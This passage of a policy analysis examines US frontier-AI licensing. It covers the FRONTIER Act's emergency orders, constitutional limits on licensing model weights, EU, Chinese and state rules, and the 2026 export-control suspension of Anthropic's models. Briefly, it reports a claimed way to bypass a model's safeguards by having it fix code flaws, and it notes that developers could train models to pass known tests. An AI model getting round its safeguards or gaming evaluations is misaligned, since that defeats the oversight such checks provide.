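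If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the company has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it waits until then, the Secretary must give a decision by 10 April. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that there is adequate evidence for it. The order expires no later than 15 April, or 7 April if the company requests the hearing on the first day.

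To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one expires, giving the facts and reasons in writing. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. Meanwhile, the company could apply to have the order cancelled and would get an answer within 14 days.

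The company could also sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn the order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so the judges would not decide for themselves how dangerous the model was. A company that defied the order would risk a fine of up to $10 million a day. That would not deter a company earning $50 million a day from the model, which is one reason for the prison terms and for letting a court order the company to comply.

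These careful limits still leave a gap in judicial review. Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary never issues a final order, a company could lose up to 45 days of sales without a judge ever examining the evidence. The Secretary could not repeat the provisional order without materially different facts. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a similar power for threats that existing standards do not cover, but with prompt judicial review. A brief court hearing within a week or two would be a sensible addition to the FRONTIER Act.

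The act's emergency power also covers too few models, because it applies only to those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used fewer, so an emergency order could not apply to them. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. A high threshold makes sense for routine paperwork, which burdens every company it covers, but much less sense for an emergency power, which burdens nobody until officials find an imminent danger.

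### Will officials abuse these powers or be afraid to use them?

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes strict technology regulation, called the 2024 bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation I've read". He objected particularly to its rule-making powers. If the agency tightened a definition or scoring rule, a court could weaken the change only if the agency had exceeded its authority or there was clear and convincing evidence that weakening it posed no major security risk. Such evidence would be extremely hard to find, because tests cannot reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

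The emergency powers justify some of the same concern. A year's suspension could destroy a company with one important product, and a general moratorium would also stop companies whose models nobody suspected. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers too, and accepted that governments might invent emergencies to use them. But he asked what critics wanted a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat. He expected presidents to act with or without a statute, and preferred that the law describe the power openly.

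The export-control order of June 2026 supports his prediction. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect against improvised orders, although an official could try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as espionage.

Officials may also be too timid. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash in October 2018. It grounded the fleet in March 2019, three days after the second crash, when China and the EU had already acted. An AI regulator could face even more pressure to wait if banks, hospitals and the armed forces all relied on the same model.

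Officials' reluctance to impose penalties also weakens deterrence, because a company considers how likely it is to be punished, not just caught. Suppose officials have a 25% chance of discovering the $1 billion violation, but only a 20% chance of imposing the full penalty if they do. The overall chance of punishment is 5%, so the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the company. A short suspension that officials regularly impose could therefore deter more violations than a permanent ban that everyone knows they won't use. Suspending only new releases could make officials more willing to act, because existing customers would keep their service.

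*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions but gives it a long list of duties. The Secretary must consult this official before issuing an emergency order, and a poorly staffed office would struggle to assemble technical evidence that could hold up at a hearing.

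The 2024 bill has an unusual provision that, according to Jules Robins, the reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, would let a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest legally challenge the agency's head for not being cautious enough. Robins worried that confidentiality rules might hinder such challenges, but the idea is good because companies will appeal refusals, while hardly anyone else is in a position to appeal an approval.

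An agency is more likely to abuse its powers when a company is out of favour with the government, and more likely to hesitate to use them when the government depends on the company. The same agency could make both mistakes. The FRONTIER Act guards better against abuse than against hesitation, since the Secretary must justify each order to Congress within three days but need not explain doing nothing after receiving a verifier's warning. Requiring written reasons for inaction, in confidence if necessary, would make it harder to ignore a warning about a company the government would rather not confront.

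## Would US courts let a licensing regime stand?

A developer that lost a frontier licence would probably sue, and American judges could overturn the decision or strike down the law behind it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) concludes that a carefully written licensing law could survive, but that no existing agency has the power to run such a regime. Alex Mark wrote the paper with a mentor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls it a starting point because the subject lies outside its team's expertise. Judges would have to reason mostly from older cases about software, newspapers and driving licences.

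### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Three parts of a frontier model might count as speech: the programs that engineers write to train and run it, the weights, and the text it produces. Mark thought courts would probably protect the programs, because engineers read and discuss them. He also expected some protection for the text, because people use models to express themselves and others have a right to read the results, though the right would belong to those people, not the model. He thought weights had a weaker claim, since they are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses the individual numbers.

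The case law on weights is less settled than he suggests. He compared weights to object code, the version of a program that computers read, and wrote that a federal appeals court had declined to protect object code in 1999. But the judges expressed no opinion on object code, as Krause (2026) noted in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, and the court later withdrew the decision. In 2001 another appeals court presumed that programmers could communicate with each other in object code as well as in source code, the version that people read. A researcher who publishes weights for other researchers to study therefore has a reasonable argument for protection.

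Krause's own opinion, for the appeals court that covers New Jersey, helps the government more. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming protection must show that their use of the code expresses something. It said judges should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what it communicates. The court did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the publisher had said too little about them in its complaint and had turned down a chance to add more.

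Under this test, the same weights might be speech when a university publishes them alongside a paper, but not when a company runs them on its servers to sell a coding assistant. In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October to the publisher's request for a further appeal (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If the justices take the case, their ruling could affect open-weight models too.

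### Permission before publication

If a model is speech, a deployment licence looks like a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark takes from that case the test that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before the government can block it. A federal judge blocked a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but a newspaper then printed similar information and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. Mark infers that outright bans on AI development or research would be risky without hard evidence of danger.

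A licence that companies can obtain by meeting known requirements is easier to defend. Mark lists four safeguards that courts have required when officials license speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The last safeguard, which puts the burden of proof on the government, conflicts with most of the licensing designs. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to prove that their models were safe enough, and Salvador's board would withhold approval until a company had met every requirement. If the government had to prove danger, it would lose whenever the evidence was unclear, which is when advocates most want caution. Advocates could cite a 1990 case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, in which three Supreme Court justices thought the government need not bear this burden because an applicant whose whole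 business depends on a licence has a strong incentive to go to court. A frontier developer has the same incentive, but the three justices were not a majority.

### Function and content

The government has an easier case when its rule targets what software does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a federal ban on distributing programs that unlock copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the code was partly speech. The ban applied because the program could unlock a disc, regardless of the ideas its author meant to convey. A professor and an inventor later argued that the same law was overbroad and a prior restraint, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024). The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of those claims. That ruling matters for the FRONTIER Act, which would send challenges to final emergency orders to the federal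 courts in Washington.

Judges apply intermediate scrutiny to rules like these, which do not single out a subject or opinion. The government has to show that the rule substantially serves an important interest. Courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy as important, so Mark expected preventing an AI catastrophe to qualify. Few rules aimed at particular content survive the strict scrutiny they face, which requires them to serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary.

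A licence could contain both content-neutral and content-based rules. Requiring a company to protect its weights from theft has nothing to do with content, but requiring its model to refuse to explain how to make a virus more contagious singles out a subject, even though the purpose is safety. Mark thought safety tests could count as content-neutral if they checked for dangerous conduct, such as seeking power, but he advised lawmakers to prepare for strict scrutiny too. Critics could add that training a model to refuse some requests can change its other answers, including political ones.

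He argued that a licensing law could pass strict scrutiny, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train two designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. He thought courts might likewise accept limits on models that help make biological weapons, but might find the risk of losing control over AI too abstract.

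The comparison is weaker for open weights. The 2010 ruling concerned people who worked directly with named groups, whereas a developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone. The government would need good evidence that publication adds a serious danger. Anderljung and colleagues required similar evidence before they would support any licensing.

### Has Congress already given an agency this power?

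Even if models are not speech, an agency can license them only if Congress has authorised it to. The Institute for Law and AI concluded in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation. It considered the Defense Production Act one of the more promising existing laws. Mark thought the act might let the government make companies report large training runs, as Matheny proposed in 2023. But Mark did not think it would let the government stop a release, because the act's purpose is to secure supplies for national defence. Existing law therefore supports registration better than it supports licensing.

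Two Supreme Court decisions make it harder for agencies to use old laws to regulate new problems. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity companies from coal towards cleaner sources, and the Court found the phrase too vague to authorise this. Mark had no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone.

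*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, although thorough and consistent reasoning from an agency may persuade them. An agency that wanted to license models under an old statute would therefore need to convince a judge that its reading was the best one.

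The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic raised the question of whether existing export law authorised it. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible, because the export rules cover "technology" as well as goods and let officials impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. A customer who sends a prompt receives an answer but not the weights, and officials had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it.

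Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The case ended after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so it did not settle the question.

Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so explicitly. For example, a law could let officials define a frontier model or change a compute threshold within stated limits, which courts would enforce. The law must also contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would invite a challenge under this requirement because it leaves the definition of its top tier to officials, although the Supreme Court has very rarely struck down a law for lacking such a principle.

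### How long it takes to write a rule

An agency with clear authority could still be too slow. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review an important proposed rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. To ask ten or more companies the same questions, the agency also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark estimated that this takes up to 208 days, but the steps he lists add up to 268.

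He wanted Congress to exempt an AI regulator from White House review and public comment. The exemption would save months but could make the rules easier to challenge in court. Judges overturn rules that are "arbitrary and capricious", including those that ignore an important part of the problem, and public comments help officials notice what they have missed. A narrower exemption would let a new threshold or test take effect immediately but require officials to take comments afterwards and confirm or change the rule within six months.

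Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", but courts interpret this exception narrowly. A federal judge blocked the pandemic mask mandate on public transport partly because health officials had misused the exception. A regulator that expects to update its tests often would be safer with its own exemption from public comment.

### Refusing and revoking a licence

The Constitution also forbids the government to take property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. An applicant has this protection only if it has a legitimate claim to the licence. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that a professor whose one-year contract had ended had no such claim to another. A company that merely hopes for a licence may likewise have no right to a hearing, but its claim is stronger if the law promises a licence to any developer that passes certain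 tests. Lawmakers could avoid creating such a claim by leaving the decision entirely to officials, but that discretion would be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

A company that already has a licence is in a stronger position. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver was likely to be at fault. Judges decide how much procedure is necessary by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest. A frontier developer has a great deal to lose, and unreliable tests make a mistake more likely, which both favour a hearing before revocation.

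In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing. A 1908 decision let Chicago destroy spoiled food before its owner had a hearing, and Mark expected courts to allow the same for a model that posed an imminent danger. The government's case would be stronger if it blocked only the dangerous function while the hearing took place, because a mistake would then do the company less harm.

Mark also recommended licences that expire unless the company renews them, so that developers do not gain a permanent claim. He thought claims of unequal treatment would usually fail, but he advised officials to record their reasons in case a company said they had singled it out. He left open whether the government might have to compensate developers for money they had already invested in a model.

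### Smith's licences and later case law

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, an analyst at RAND, proposed that the government could license hardware, training and deployment separately. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith recommended security requirements at each stage, regular tests during training and before release, and monitoring afterwards. He concentrates on design and, despite the subtitle's mention of "legal considerations", does not discuss free speech, the major questions doctrine or due process.

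Later cases make some of Smith's licences look legally safer than others. A hardware licence would mostly regulate buildings, chips and network security, so it would restrict little speech, if any. A training licence comes closer to restricting speech because it could limit researchers who want to test their ideas. A deployment licence for open weights carries the most legal risk because it controls publication. Separate licences therefore have a legal advantage that Smith did not mention. If a court struck down the rules for open weights, the security rules for data centres could survive. Congress should state in the law that it wants the remaining parts to stand.

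Smith suggested that the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency could issue the licences. Commerce's experience with export controls or Energy's with supercomputers would help officials judge applications but would not give them legal authority. He also wanted a regulator that could respond quickly and flexibly to breakthroughs. That is good advice, but after *Loper Bright* Congress would have to write the flexibility into the statute.

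### Writing a law that is easier to defend

Congress should state plainly that the agency can refuse or revoke permission to train or release a model, and name the severe harms that justify doing so. The criteria should also be questions that evidence can answer. Krause rejected a claim that New Jersey's law was too vague, because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact. Whether a model can break into a specified type of network without help is a similar question. A developer's reputation, which the 2024 bill would have officials score, is much more subjective.

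Companies need to know these criteria in advance. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, warns that voluntary systems can become less voluntary over time, especially when their standards are classified or opaque. Officials would have to keep some test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But officials could still publish the abilities they test and the pass marks, and let a judge examine the questions in private.

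The law also needs a deadline, such as the 60 days in the 2024 bill, and a rule for what happens if officials miss it. Automatic approval could release a dangerous model just because the agency was short of staff, while automatic refusal would punish the company for the agency's delay. A better rule would let the company go straight to a judge, who could order a decision within days.

A company should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and then to a court that can examine the evidence. This should apply to temporary orders too, including the provisional ones in the FRONTIER Act. The appeal also has to be quick, because if a company wins after a year, its model may no longer be worth releasing.

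## How close have governments come to these designs?

Governments have so far adopted mostly the milder parts of these designs. Several require developers to report to officials or publish safety documents, but neither US nor EU law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. China requires approval for many AI services open to the public, largely to control their output. The table compares the main rules and the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed.

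| Rule | Trigger | When officials or the public learn of a model or developer | Power to stop a release | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, now revoked | More than 10^26 FLOP | During planning and training | None | The order set none |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | Within two weeks of the developer knowing it will reach the threshold | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
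| China's filing rules | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Before public launch | Can withhold acceptance | Other laws set it |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | By release | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Company files before it develops or operates a model | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
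| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for rich companies | By release, and large companies file every year | Emergency orders only | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

### Telling the government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created something close to a national registry. It relied on the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested that April. Any company training a model above the threshold, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. But customers did not have to check whether a developer had reported, so a company that failed to report could have kept selling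 to them.

Hadfield and her coauthors were right that a registry could start under existing law, but a president can also end such a registry alone. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on quarterly reports.

The EU's duty to notify is in a statute, which makes it harder to remove. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole EU market. Since developers can estimate compute in advance, the Commission may hear about a model before training begins. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable, which partly makes up for compute's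 weakness as a measure. The 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier examples would come under the EU's rules but none of the American ones in the table.

Once a model is covered, its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, but it does not need approval before release. This is the middle option that Anderljung and colleagues described, compulsory standards with a supervisory authority. The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined $600 million, whereas a first violation in New York would cost it at most $1 million.

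China's rules have a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. Officials test the service and can withhold acceptance, so the filing works much like a deployment licence. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers were to keep at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample. The questions mostly concern topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy.

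China has therefore published a pass mark for general-purpose models, which American advocates of licensing have found very hard to do. But a pass mark is much easier to write for forbidden topics, where officials can read the answers, than for a dangerous ability that testers may fail to draw out. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally, so they leave the same gap as Hadfield's registry.

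### What the American states require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Illinois's SB 315 also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI. Both laws require companies to explain their own precautions but let them decide whether to release a model.

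The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, includes a form of registration. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. For a private company, the owners include everyone who holds at least 5% or did so in the past five years. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed and charges them for the cost of running the system.

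The act gives officials no criteria for refusing a statement, although its wording resembles a licensing law because the activity is illegal until the company has filed. The statement contains almost nothing about the company's models, whereas McKernon and colleagues wanted each model's size, compute, data and test results. New York registers companies rather than models, which fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach better, but the law still uses a compute threshold to decide which companies it covers.

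The penalty for not filing is also small for the companies covered, which all have more than $500 million in annual revenue. At $1,000 a day, a company that didn't file for a year would owe $365,000 plus its share of the costs. The penalty for failing to publish a required document or to follow the company's own framework can be much larger, up to the maximum in the table.

California and New York both considered stricter laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but amendments removed it and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

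### Verifiers in place of approval

In Congress, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have come closest to the academic designs. Their 2023 framework proposed a licensing regime run by an independent body, and their 2025 bill would bar companies from deploying advanced models without taking part in a federal testing programme. The two main proposals of 2026 rely on private reviewers instead. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have CAISI supervise private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have the government license private verifiers but not the models.

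The bill text from Rep. Trahan's office has three tiers. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer is "large" if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit and file a statement like New York's, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating without one. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, and only developers in that tier need a licensed verifier.

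The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier has the harder job of judging whether that framework is good enough. Under the bill, a framework is good enough if it reduces risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much as the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks. Nobody has reliable figures for either the benefits or the risk, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

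A verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. The government would receive that opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill sets fines for withholding records or missing a report, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice. A company could therefore keep selling a model that its verifier considered too risky, unless the Secretary of Commerce found the danger imminent.

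The bill's licensing of verifiers follows Hadfield and Clark's logic and may reflect their influence. Applicants would propose their own test methods, and officials would decide whether the methods were adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to be unsafe, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers a good reason to write harsh reports. But the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Hadfield and Clark criticised the similar protection that credit rating agencies had before 2008.

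The bill would give officials 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its licence. If the bill became law in January 2027, the first compulsory assessments might not start until mid-2028. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would rule out a state licensing scheme based on catastrophic risk, and could displace New York's registration.

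### The summer of 2026

The Trump administration considered licensing before choosing a milder approach, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. On 2 June 2026 the president signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", whom officials would help to choose. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

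Early critics thought the order was too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wrote on 5 June in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had built the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

A week later the government acted under a different law. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic disabled both models for all users to make sure it complied.

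Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to the statement, officials had described only a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but officials published no evidence that could be used to check its account.

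On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it told officials who was taking part, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. The company did not want this to become standard practice, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer networks. It cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

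The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online the next day. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

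The voluntary framework that the June order called for was reportedly ready in early August, but the administration kept it secret. In October the White House and some of the leading companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is also voluntary. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

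### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the administration's framework as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. He added that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. His earlier article for the think tank explains that the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, these steps together create a licence, though no single one does. After Anthropic lost access to its own market, every other developer had reason to treat a request from officials as an order.

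People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions about the voluntary programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted when Trump signed the June order that the programme would in practice be a mandatory approval system, and considered the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes proof. Rinehart and Kahn largely agree.

The contrary view rests on the June order, which does not require developers to submit models and sets no penalty for refusing. In July, after the action against Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service still read the order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance, and it worried that major developers might decline to take part. It treated the Anthropic suspension as a separate approach, but one that could affect how companies behave. On this view, the government used export controls once, for a specific security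 concern, and then removed them.

Each side is right about part of the episode. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models. OpenAI never needed one, and could legally have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Its decision not to shows how powerful a threat can be, but a threat is less predictable than a licence and depends on officials being willing to repeat it. The government is probably best described as having the power to stop particular models, and companies ask first to avoid its use. This gives the government much of the control a licensing authority would have, without the duties.

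Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let a president restrict models temporarily, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He mainly fears favouritism. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's product while clearing its competitor's. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts since February, so even a sound decision against the company was bound to look suspicious.

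### Standards, triggers, deadlines and appeals

The academic designs would limit officials as well as developers. Salvador's agency, for example, would agree with each company on a list of requirements before formal tests began. Anthropic had no such list in June 2026. It argued that if one narrow way around the safeguards justified a recall, no company could release a new model. The government never published a standard for what would justify a recall. The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this. Before making a final order, the Secretary must apply any published methods in a technical assessment, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any.

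The order's trigger is a test of hacking ability, which can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. Because the test is classified, developers cannot work out for themselves whether a model under development qualifies, though they can ask officials. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

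The government acted surprisingly quickly. Anthropic's models were under control for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 waited 12 days between its limited and broad launches, not counting the talks beforehand. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have allowed 60 days for an ordinary permit. But neither company knew how long it would have to wait. The June order limits early access to 30 days but sets no deadline for a decision on public release, so the next review could take much longer.

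Appeals are the weakest point. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. American export law also exempts licensing decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge an agency in court, leaving mainly constitutional claims and arguments that officials exceeded their powers.

The FRONTIER Act's hearings, court review and limits on using other laws would help, but they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The government could still restrict any model below that threshold with the methods it used in June.
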